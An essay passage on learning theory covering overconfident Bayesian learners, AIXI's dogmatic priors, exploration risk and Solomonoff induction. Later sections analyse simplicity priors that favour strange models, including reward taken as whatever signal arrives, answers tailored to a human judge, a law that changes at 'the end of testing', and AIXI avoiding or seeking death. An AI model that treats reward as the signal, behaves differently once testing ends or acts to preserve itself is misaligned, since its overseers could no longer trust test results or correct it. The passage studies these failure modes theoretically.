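| Underconfident, new feedback each time | 3.1 too high | 1.7 too high | 1.6 too high |
| Underconfident, control rounds | 3.4 too high | 3.0 too high | 3.1 too high |

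The overconfident men became more mistaken as they received more information, but only when the information depended on their own guesses. The underconfident men overshot and then corrected about half of their error. Both patterns match the theory. The overconfident men's guesses clearly dropped from the second to the fourth, though the drop from the third to the fourth was too small to distinguish from chance.

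The effect was also smaller than predicted. Men this overconfident should have ended 7.8 too low. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute the gap to some of the men changing their minds about their ability, which the theory rules out. By the end, the average overconfident participant overrated himself by 16.5 percentiles, down from 29.4. Still, almost 80% of those who were overconfident at the start remained so.

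About 150 other men did the same task, but with payoffs that depended on a stranger's rank instead of their own. Men who overrated the stranger made final guesses about 1.1 closer to the number than men who overrated themselves did. Self-esteem therefore seems to make the problem worse, but it isn't the whole cause, because some misguided learning remained when the rank was a stranger's.

*Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023) reports a longer experiment that supports only part of the theory. Participants invested in a project of unknown quality over 1,000 periods, and their profit also depended on how they had ranked in an intelligence test. Before they started investing, 34% were certain that their ability score was higher than it was. As predicted, these people's investment choices got worse over time, and by the end they were investing significantly too little. But those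 whose feedback came from their own investments did no worse than those whose feedback came from a fixed investment announced in advance.

The theory may predict only a small difference between participants who generate their own feedback and those who don't. In Özyılmaz's model, the best investment equals the quality of the project. Suppose that quality is 50 and that a participant has an ability of 40 but is certain it is 60. The participant's estimate of quality falls to 40.9 if the feedback comes from a fixed investment of 50, and to 40 if it comes from the participant's own choices, a gap that would be hard to detect. But the small gap can't fully explain the results, because participants who generated their own feedback departed sharply from the path the theory predicts, while the others ended close to it. Özyılmaz also found that overconfident participants became less overconfident.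 The decrease appeared larger when they controlled the feedback, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Where false certainty comes from, and room for doubt

The theory starts with an agent that is already overconfident, but a learner can also become overconfident from evidence that it selects. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) argue in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* that investors judge their skill by how many shares they have sold at a profit and at a loss, and largely ignore the shares they still hold. Investors tend to sell winners and keep losers, so this count makes them seem more skilled than they are. In an experiment, a computer sold winners from some participants' portfolios and losers from others'. Both groups had picked about 5.8 good shares on average, but those whose winners had been sold were more confident that they could outperform others.

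Heidhues and colleagues show how a bias of this sort can start misguided learning. In a variant of their model, the agent is unsure of its ability and sees total output and a measure of its own relative contribution, which it reads as 2 units higher than it is. It takes the average of the two as an unbiased estimate of its ability, so it becomes certain of a value that is 1 unit too high. Its belief about the circumstances then goes wrong exactly as before.

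An agent has a better chance of correcting a mistaken belief about its ability if it gives the true value even a small prior probability. In the worked example, the agent sees results at many different actions as it moves from action 0 to action −5, and no single value of the circumstances fits all of them if ability is 1. An agent that is certain its ability is 1 can't use this evidence to correct its belief.

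An agent that has some doubt about its ability can still fail to learn the truth. If it has only ever taken action −5, "ability 1 and circumstances −5" and "ability 0 and circumstances 0" both predict an output of −4, and the agent can't tell them apart until it tries another action. Özyılmaz makes the same point about investors who give their true ability some probability. They can learn how often each investment they make succeeds without learning how much of that success is due to them. Economists have begun to study agents who can discover that their model is wrong. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021), for example, study agents who learn about their ability and their circumstances at the same time.

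### An agent that never leaves its policy

The overconfident agent's prior excluded the truth, but an agent may never learn to act well even if its prior includes every computable world. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

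A policy is a rule that chooses an action after every possible history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its expected future rewards. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy $\pi$ and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. They call this a dogmatic prior.

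To construct one, they begin with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and add a punishing world $\nu$. This world behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter allow, and $\xi'$ is still universal because every world in $\xi$ keeps some weight.

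Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen the history $h$. Both parts of the mixture gave that history the same probability, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(\nu\mid h)}{P(\xi\mid h)}=\frac{1/2}{\varepsilon/2}\times\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the punishing world has about 99% of the probability at the start and keeps it, however long the history.

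If the agent leaves $\pi$, it expects 0 with probability 99% and at most 1 otherwise, so leaving is worth at most about 0.0099. This limit includes any later gain from what it learns by leaving. If it stays, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so staying is worth whatever $\xi$ predicts. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If $\pi$ is "always press the left button", which gives a reward of 0.02 each time, the agent will press it forever, even if the right button would give 1.

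This agent predicts very well. The prior penalizes each world in the original mixture by less than 8 extra bits, so by the bound for mixtures, the agent's total log loss on any sequence of observations exceeds that of $\xi$ by less than 8 bits. Such a prior would do almost no damage to a learner that only predicts. It ruins AIXI because good predictions along the path the agent takes don't show whether it is right about the paths it avoids.

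Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. In a simple illustration, the agent has two buttons whose meanings may be swapped at each step, and every pattern of swaps is equally likely. Earlier presses give the agent no evidence about whether the meanings are swapped now. Under this prior, every action looks equally good at every step, so the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

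Both constructions need a strange choice of universal machine, the computer whose programming language determines which worlds count as simple. Leike and Hutter call the one behind the indifference prior unnatural, because the proof requires its shortest program to be longer than the agent's lifetime in steps. A dogmatic prior is also hard to defend, because it gives almost all its weight (about 99% when $\varepsilon=0.01$) to a world designed around one policy. If a prior made that world a billion times less probable than $\xi$, the threat would hardly matter.

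A prior that gives the punishing world much less weight can still stop an agent from exploring if the agent expects enough reward from its current policy. If the punishing world is only as probable as $\xi$, departing from that policy is worth at most 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.6 from its current policy will never try another. AIXI can explore too little even without an adversarial prior. Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI fails to become optimal, even in the long run, in some computable environments.

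"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that the choice of universal machine can affect AIXI's performance far more than it affects prediction. Changing the machine changes the number of errors a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant, but AIXI has no such limit. A suitable dogmatic prior can make it imitate any computable policy almost perfectly, including a very bad one.

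### Exploration as a remedy and a danger

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions it doesn't currently think best. Leike and Hutter say that adding exploration can alleviate the problem, as can optimism, which makes an agent favour actions that might turn out well. Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent from time to time draws one world at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that world were real.

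With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from $\xi$ instead of the punishing world. If each such draw makes the agent leave $\pi$, the chance that it has left at least once after 300 draws is about 95%. If the punishing world is false, the first reward above 0 after the agent leaves $\pi$ rules that world out, because such a reward has probability zero in that world. The agent can then learn which button is better.

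But if the punishing world is real, the same agent still has about a 95% chance of leaving within 300 draws, after which it gets nothing for the rest of time. It can't tell whether that world is real until it leaves. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter argue more generally that an agent that explores enough to learn how to act well risks irreversible harm.

If each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster from which the agent can't recover, the chance of disaster is 63% after 1,000 experiments and over 99% after 5,000. Experimenting less often over time slows this down. An agent that experiments with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ does so only about 14 times on average in its first million steps, which keeps the risk over that period to about 1.4%. But it never stops experimenting, so if the risk per experiment stays the same, disaster is eventually certain. With probability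 $1/t^2$ instead, the agent runs fewer than two experiments on average in its entire lifetime, so it will probably survive them but may never test the action it most needed to know about.

Many guarantees for learning agents avoid this conflict by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. That is reasonable for a program that plays a video game and can start again, but not for one that runs a chemical plant, where it may get only one attempt at some actions. Before such an attempt, the agent can judge whether the action is safe only from its prior and what it can infer from similar cases. Pessimistic agents, and agents that ask a person before trying something new, learn more slowly but make fewer irreversible mistakes.

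### Trapped priors in people

Some writers on rationality suggest that phobias and political prejudices work in a similar way, and call them "trapped priors". In their account, perception blends what the senses report with what the person expects. Suppose someone expects a dog to be 9 out of 10 on a scale of danger, and the dog's actual behaviour would rate 1. If expectation has 80% of the weight, the encounter feels like a 7.4. The person remembers it as another frightening encounter, and the fear grows even though the dog did nothing.

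A person with a trapped prior meets the dog but misreads what happens, whereas AIXI with a dogmatic prior processes its evidence correctly but never takes the actions that would show the prior is wrong. The person also departs from Bayes' rule by counting the prior twice, once in forming the perception and again when treating that perception as new evidence. An exact Bayesian would count the dog's calm behaviour as evidence of safety, however much it had feared the dog beforehand.

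The idea is a conjecture, and its supporters haven't specified exactly what error in weighing evidence would produce the trap. They point to the treatment of phobias by gradual exposure, which might start with pictures of dogs and work up to a real one. This fits the idea, since expectation has less to distort in a mild experience. But avoidance alone would explain it equally well, because someone who keeps away from dogs never collects the evidence that would reassure them.

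They also cite a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same conflicting studies, and both sides then said they were more certain of their original view. People may say this because they feel better able to defend their position, even if their beliefs haven't changed. Bayesian learners who see the same evidence can also come to disagree more, like the two people who read the same laboratory reports on a chemical. To show that a prior is trapped, an experimenter would have to control what people see and separately measure what they perceive and what they conclude from it.

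## Simplicity as a prior

A universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, but it can still be dogmatic, like the one that kept AIXI on a bad policy. The best-known way of distributing this weight follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this advice into a prior, using the length of the computer program that encodes a hypothesis to measure its simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that his method solves the problem of inductive inference. If they are right, nobody needs judgement to choose a prior.

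### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine $U$ print it:

$$K_U(x)=\min_p\{\text{length}(p): U(p)=x\}.$$

A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints them has to contain the whole string. The complexity of a world model is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

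Solomonoff's prior gives a world model $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves a model's weight. The programs are written in a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

Another definition leads to almost the same prior. Toss a coin for each bit of a program and let the machine run the result. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is

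$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where the sum leaves out programs that would still print $x$ without their last bits. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of coming up. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. They see this as a justification of Occam's razor, because the coin treats all programs of the same length alike and short programs still end up with most of the weight.

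Suppose two hypotheses about the weather differ by 20 bits in description length. The simple one gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day. The complex one adds a rule that picks the likelier outcome for each day and gives it a probability of 68.4%. The prior favours the simple hypothesis by $2^{20}$, or about a million, to 1. If the complex one is true, it gains 0.45 bits of evidence on each day that the likelier outcome occurs and loses 0.66 bits on each day that it doesn't. The average gain is 0.1 bits per day, so the odds should be even after about 20/0.1 = 200 days.

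| Days | Average odds for the complex hypothesis | Typical effect of chance, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 to 1,024 | 5 |
| 200 | even | 7 |
| 300 | 1,024 to 1 | 9 |
| 400 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 10 |

Twenty bits is a small gap, about two and a half characters of ordinary program text. A gap of 1,000 bits would take about 10,000 days to close.

### What the prior guarantees

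Suppose the data come from some computable source $\mu$, which may be random and whose observations may depend on one another in any way. For sequences of zeros and ones, Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+c ,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$ and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the source. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 plus $c$. An error of 0.1 in the predicted probabilities adds 0.02 to the total. Leaving $c$ aside, the predictor can therefore expect to make errors that large no more than about 35,000 times in all of time. The result follows from the log-loss bound for mixtures, because the squared error at each step is never larger than the expected excess log loss.

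Nobody knows how to check whether nature is computable, but the log-loss bound applies even if the source is not. On any sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any given computable predictor.

A further theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Universal machines can run each other's programs with the help of an interpreter. If an interpreter of $c$ bits lets machine $U$ run programs written for machine $V$, then putting it in front of $V$'s shortest program for $x$ gives a program for $U$. Therefore

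$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c .$$

This is the invariance theorem. Since $c$ is the same for every string, it is a negligible share of the total complexity when a string is complex enough. But it can be large compared with the gap between two hypotheses. Suppose a 100-bit interpreter translates in each direction. A hypothesis that is 20 bits simpler than its rival on one machine could be as much as 180 bits more complex on the other. In that case, if each observation gave 0.1 bits of evidence for the first hypothesis, a learner using the second machine would need 1,800 observations to bring the odds to even.

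### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

Sterkenburg's short proof extends the construction that defeated the Laplace learner in the first section to every computable predictor. A program runs the predictor on the sequence so far, adds a symbol that the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less (0 if there is a tie), and repeats forever. The sequence is computable because a program prints it, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. After $n$ symbols the predictor has lost at least $n$ bits, while one that used the program to predict would have lost none.

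A Bayesian mixture over all computable world models would learn this sequence, because the sequence is one of its hypotheses. The mixture therefore can't be computable. The difficulty is in listing the hypotheses, because some programs that look like world models run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify them all.

The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's approach rigorous, dealt with this by including the defective programs, whose probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. A computer can list this larger class and approximate $M(x)$ from below with estimates that never decrease. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the estimate of that ratio can go up or down.

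Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can give estimates that rise toward the probabilities assigned by Solomonoff's predictor. If one existed, an adversary could print ones until the estimated probability of another one rose above 1/2, print a zero, and start again. Each run of ones would end, because the predictor would learn the pattern if the ones continued forever, and the estimate would eventually pass 1/2. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give a one more than half the probability just before each of infinitely many zeros. This contradicts the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence.

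The remaining option is a series of estimates that converge on the right prediction, with no way to tell how close any of them is. Anyone using them has to stop at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

The proof shows that every predictor anyone can run leaves out some computable patterns, and the choice of what to leave out is an inductive bias. It doesn't show that a computable predictor will fail in practice, because the sequence in the proof comes from a source that runs a copy of the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The weather, for example, presumably doesn't do that.

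### The search for a natural machine

The constant in the invariance theorem can be enormous. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary universal computer gives a string of a million coin tosses a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then designs another computer that prints the string if its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on the ordinary computer if the input begins with 1. The new computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

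By the log-loss bound, a predictor based on this odd computer loses at most one bit more in total than one based on the ordinary computer, because the odd computer only halves the prior probability of everything other than its built-in string. The danger comes from a built-in string that agrees with the data for a long time. Suppose that "emeralds are always green" takes 50 bits on the ordinary computer, and that the odd computer has "green until 2030, then blue" built in as a 1-bit program. Both hypotheses fit every emerald before 2030 perfectly, so in 2030 the learner using the odd computer gives odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 that the next emerald will be blue. If it is green, the learner loses about 50 bits on that one prediction, and its total loss is still within the bound.

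Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude such a machine as unnatural. They point out that hiding a long string in a new programming language gains nothing if we measure the length of programs after translating them into the processor's own language. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short program can interpret it on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that no agreed reference machine exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

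Müller tried to derive naturalness from the computers themselves. The odd computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. Perhaps unnatural computers are harder to imitate. To test this, he studied a random walk in which each input bit turns one universal computer into another. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer was.

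No such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. Müller's proof constructs a chain of them. The $i$-th computer reads $i$ bits, and unless they are all zeros it turns into the next computer in the chain. A walk that enters at the beginning stays on the chain forever with probability at least

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.29 .$$

Because the walk can wander off and never come back, its long-run share of time at any particular computer is zero.

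Some smaller, still infinite, families of computers do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the family. Müller shows that renaming all the output strings by a computable rule turns any such family into another that is mathematically just as good but gives different probabilities to the same string. He compares this to describing the particles in a box of gas, where one format may list positions first and another velocities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own approach, so they don't prove this general conclusion, but his argument for it is persuasive. A speaker of "grue" and "bleen" renames observations in the same way, and the mathematics of programs gives no reason to prefer our names.

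### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary. Defenders of the prior reply that Solomonoff priors for different machines give positive probability to the same events, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem each prior assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that computers can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. According to Sterkenburg, Neth argues that defenders can't give both replies at once.

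Two computable approximations made by different people can keep giving different predictions forever, even on the same data. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence on which the first approximation never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. The second approximation may include that sequence among its hypotheses, with a penalty of, say, 500 bits. If the data follow the sequence, the second approximation eventually gives each next symbol a probability close to 1, while the first never goes above 1/2.

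One response is to accept only approximations that give zero probability to the same events. Their predictions would merge, but only because their users had all ruled out the same computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender could also argue that the incomputable prior is the learner's real prior and that the approximation only represents it. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical learner, since all its predictions come from the approximation.

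The dilemma means that the theorem no longer applies to real approximations, so it can't guarantee that they will merge. Two of them could still have many hypotheses in common and merge on all the data anyone ever collects.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the universal prior's success, because fair coin tosses, which favour short programs, are only one way to produce it. Generating the program's bits with a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten gives the same class of universal priors. With that coin, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 35% and a program of three zeros only 0.1%, so the longer program gets more weight. Mixtures of Levin's models with any computable positive weights also give the same class.

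A learner with any of these priors can learn every computable source, and the proof requires only that every hypothesis has nonzero weight. If the weights of "always a one" and some million-bit hypothesis were swapped, the learner would still learn an endless run of ones, but its error bound for that run would be far higher.

A partial answer is that nobody can give infinitely many hypotheses equal positive weights, since the total would exceed 1. Any prior over an infinite list must give most of the hypotheses very little weight, and ordering them by program length seems sensible. But the mathematics allows any order. Sterkenburg also points out that every predictor gives higher probability to what is simple by some measure, because one can always treat minus the logarithm of a probability as a description length. For the reversed learner in the first section, 10011 has a length of 4.3 bits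 and 11111 has a length of 9.5 bits, so 11111 is the more complicated sequence by this measure.

The weights a prior assigns do affect how fast a learner learns. A predictor that favours short programs makes few errors if the true world has a short program on the predictor's machine. Someone who already expects the world to be simple in this sense therefore has a good reason to use it. The success of science may support that expectation, but only through induction, so the prior can't in turn justify induction.

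### The prior as an ideal

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard", and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would give perfect moves. No computer can search that far, but a program that searched part of the way beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The comparison has a weakness, because the rules of chess fix what perfect play is, whereas Solomonoff's ideal changes with the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method is an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method, and it gives no basis for choosing the approximations that are better in the short run. In his view, it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

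Solomonoff's method remains influential in machine-learning theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report Hutter co-wrote, uses it to set an upper limit on machine intelligence. The report states that the method has the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments. If that average is weighted by the universal prior, the claim is less impressive than it sounds, because every Bayesian predictor, including the coin-flip learner that never learns anything, has the lowest expected log loss under its own prior.

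Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet is a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They treat this as support for a conjecture about how far current methods can go, but say a large gap between theory and practice remains. They concede that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and tentatively suggest addressing this by training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. That seems sensible, but it replaces a prior that was meant to need no knowledge of the world with one that people build by choosing data.

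Sterkenburg raises a similar objection to work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found a simplicity bias in neural networks and likened it to Solomonoff's prior. He accepts that the bias may help explain why networks generalise well, but he thinks calling it a stand-in for a universal prior adds nothing. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

### What holds after finitely many observations

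Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, which is true if one fixes the machine before the data grows. But for any finite sequence, however long, and any continuation of it, there is a universal machine that predicts that continuation, as the computer with the built-in emerald hypothesis shows. They also propose putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that no sequence is short in practice. This helps against hypotheses that conflict with that knowledge, but not against one that agrees with all of it and predicts a change tomorrow.

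Some results apply to particular moments. After $n$ ones, Solomonoff's predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. The program "print $n$ ones and then a zero" is short when $n$ is easy to describe, so the predictor gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend the difference by arguing that simple numbers often mark changes in the world.

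Another bound covers only future errors. It replaces the complexity of the source with the source's complexity given the data so far, plus the complexity of $n$. Suppose a source prints the same million-bit picture repeatedly. At the start, the bound on the total error is about 693,000. After one copy it falls to a small constant, because a short program can repeat a picture it already has. If the source is about to change in a complicated way, however, the data so far help little and the bound stays high, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether such a change is coming.

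The constants in both results depend on the machine and have no known useful bound that holds for all machines. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the prior's optimality may therefore be only asymptotic, and that other methods may do better on short sequences and specific problems. Convergence to the true probabilities and agreement between learners who use different machines are also guaranteed only in the long run.

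The log-loss bound is the exception, because it holds after every observation and has no hidden constant. A computable approximation keeps the bound for the hypotheses it includes, using the penalties it assigns to them. But the bound limits only the total loss, so a learner can satisfy it while being almost certain of something false about the next observation.

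## Simple models that fit the data and misdescribe the world

A simplicity prior can assign substantial probability to a model that people would find bizarre, if its program is short. If the model also fits everything the learner has observed, the data don't rule it out. How much harm it does depends on when its predictions first differ from those of the model people meant the learner to find, and on what the learner does then.

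| Subject | Intended model | Strange model | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law of nature | The law always holds | The law holds until date T, then changes | After T |
| A box that answers questions about programs | Every answer is right | The box is an ordinary computer with a time limit | On programs that stop only after the limit |
| The learner's own hardware | Damage can change how the learner chooses | Nothing in the world can change how it chooses | When something damages the hardware |
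| Reward | Reward reflects the state of the world | Reward is whatever signal arrives | When the signal stops matching the state |
| Answers to questions | The right answer is the true one | The right answer is what a human judge would believe | When the judge is mistaken |

### A law with an expiry date

Suppose a pump has obeyed a simple law every day so far. In a rival model, the pump obeys that law until day T and another law afterwards. Its program contains the original law, the new law and T. Specifying T among the next 1,048,576 days (about 2,900 years) takes 20 bits. If the new law and the instruction to switch take another 10 bits, each such model is about a billion times less probable than the permanent law. There are about a million of these models, so together they have about a thousandth of the permanent law's probability.

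No observation before day T changes the odds between a permanent law and a model in which the law changes on day T, because both predict every earlier day equally well. Each ordinary day rules out only the model that predicted a change that day, and the odds among the rest stay the same. After ten years, the learner still gives a change tomorrow a probability of about one in a billion. Laplace's rule would put the chance of an exception at 1 in 3,652, so the simplicity prior is far more confident in the law, even though it gives some weight to models with a change date. Those models deserve some weight, since tax rates and train timetables do change on dates fixed in advance.

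The danger comes from dates that take few bits to specify. If T takes 3 bits instead of 20, the dated model has a total penalty of 13 bits, which makes it only 8,192 times less probable than the permanent law. An agent that would gain 10,000 units if the law changed that day, and lose 1 unit otherwise, should then act as if it will change. The number of bits a date takes depends on what the rest of the program already describes. If the program already distinguishes testing from normal use, specifying T as "the end of testing" takes very few bits, and every test result then comes from before T.

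### A box that answers uncomputable questions

No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. An imaginary device that can do this is called a halting oracle. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens offering to sell such devices to Earth. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud has a universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero. It attributes the sample's record to chance and forbids the purchase. Dai argues that enough evidence would convince people, so the prior fails to capture what they mean by induction.

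The story is right that the predictor gives zero probability to the box being a halting oracle, but wrong that its predictions are therefore no better than chance. No computable hypothesis can predict all the oracle's answers, because a program that did so would solve the halting problem. But many computable hypotheses fit all the answers so far. In one, the box runs each program for a trillion steps and answers "never stops" if the program is still running. This model fails if the box correctly answers "stops" for a program that takes two trillion steps, and the predictor then shifts to models with higher limits. It can keep doing this without ever settling, like Shalizi's learner, which keeps moving to models with longer memories. The predictor therefore predicts the right answer to most ordinary questions but goes wrong on programs that run for an extraordinarily long time before they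 stop.

The scientists can't do much better. They can confirm "stops" by running the program, but they need a proof to confirm "never stops". Their tests therefore can't distinguish an oracle from a fast computer with a high limit. Unlike the predictor, though, they can give the oracle some probability.

When Dai (2009) raised the problem again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the universal prior. He argued that it is meant to predict as well as any computable method, whether or not the world is computable. A person who believes in oracles but predicts by a computable method is, in effect, one of the prior's hypotheses. Sterkenburg likewise distinguishes a predictor that is reliable in every computable world from one that is optimal among computable methods. The log-loss bound guarantees this kind of optimality.

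Dai replied that a bound on log loss doesn't protect a gambler. Suppose a being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute what no ordinary computer can, always shows the symbol that the universal predictor considers less likely. The predictor guesses wrong every time. The rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often, because a predictor that kept guessing 0 would see only ones and eventually switch to guessing 1, and the being would then show 0. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the predictor's log loss, while a fair-coin model loses exactly 1 bit each time. Because the bound limits the total difference, the predictor's probabilities must approach 1/2. A gambler who relies on the predictor keeps losing even bets, but the expected gain it assigns to each bet approaches zero, so slightly worse odds would eventually stop the gambler from betting.

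Another of Dai's games has no adversary. The sequence consists of runs of ones separated by single zeros, and the run lengths are Busy Beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if a zero appears. After the first few runs, a person does best by always betting on 1. The universal predictor bets on 0 whenever it can describe the current position in fewer than about 100 bits, for instance when a run reaches exactly twice the length of the last one. Each run has fewer than $2^{100}$ such positions, so the predictor loses less than 1 unit per run through these mistakes. Over infinitely many runs its total loss grows without limit, but it is a vanishing share of what both players win.

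The predictor can also miss a simple relation between two things it can't predict separately. Suppose a second box repeats every answer the first one gives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second symbol copies the one before it. On some uncomputable sequences of this kind, Solomonoff's predictor never learns to predict the copies reliably. The log-loss bound permits this because gains on the originals can offset losses on the copies. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 at each step removes the failure. The theorem doesn't show that a real halting oracle would produce such a sequence.

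Basing the prior on more powerful machines doesn't solve Dai's original problem. A prior over machines with halting oracles would allow for the aliens' box, but it would give zero probability to a device that solved the halting problem for those machines. Dai also considered weighting hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in set theory, and found that this rules out a device that can decide every statement of set theory. His later argument applies to any prior over numbers. "The smallest number to which the prior gives less than some extremely small probability" is a short description, yet the number it describes is extremely improbable under the prior.

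One reply, in the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, is that nobody could use this description to compute the number, so there is no reason for a prior over programs to favour it. This satisfies someone who wants only computable predictions, but not someone who wants the prior to allow for every world people can describe. The post leaves open whether an AI with such a prior might still do as well as any other AI people could build, despite its incorrect beliefs. In Dai's story, the AI causes harm because it bases its decision on whether the box is an oracle. It could have allowed the sale if it had instead estimated how useful the next million answers would be.

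### A learner that stands outside its world

All of AIXI's hypotheses assume that nothing in the world can change how AIXI chooses its actions. Each hypothesis takes those actions as input and returns observations and rewards, so none describes a world in which a falling anvil could damage AIXI's decision-making. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to reach into the room. The assumption adds no complexity penalty to one hypothesis over another, because every hypothesis makes it.

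*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops this criticism as a dialogue and lists three symptoms: AIXI treats itself as immortal, cares only about its own inputs, and doesn't try to improve itself. The assumption also excludes some worlds that contain other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI.

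AIXI can represent death in one sense, however, because its hypotheses may give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it neither observes nor acts. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its world and gets rewards between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death. If its designers make all the rewards negative, the agent seeks death, because 0 is then the best outcome available.

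An agent that has to learn its risk of death never observes its own death. Suppose the world kills the agent with probability 1% at each step, and the agent compares the true model with one that is identical except that it contains no risk of death. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds for the safe model by 1/0.99. If the odds start even, they reach about 152 to 1 after 500 steps and 23,000 to 1 after 1,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

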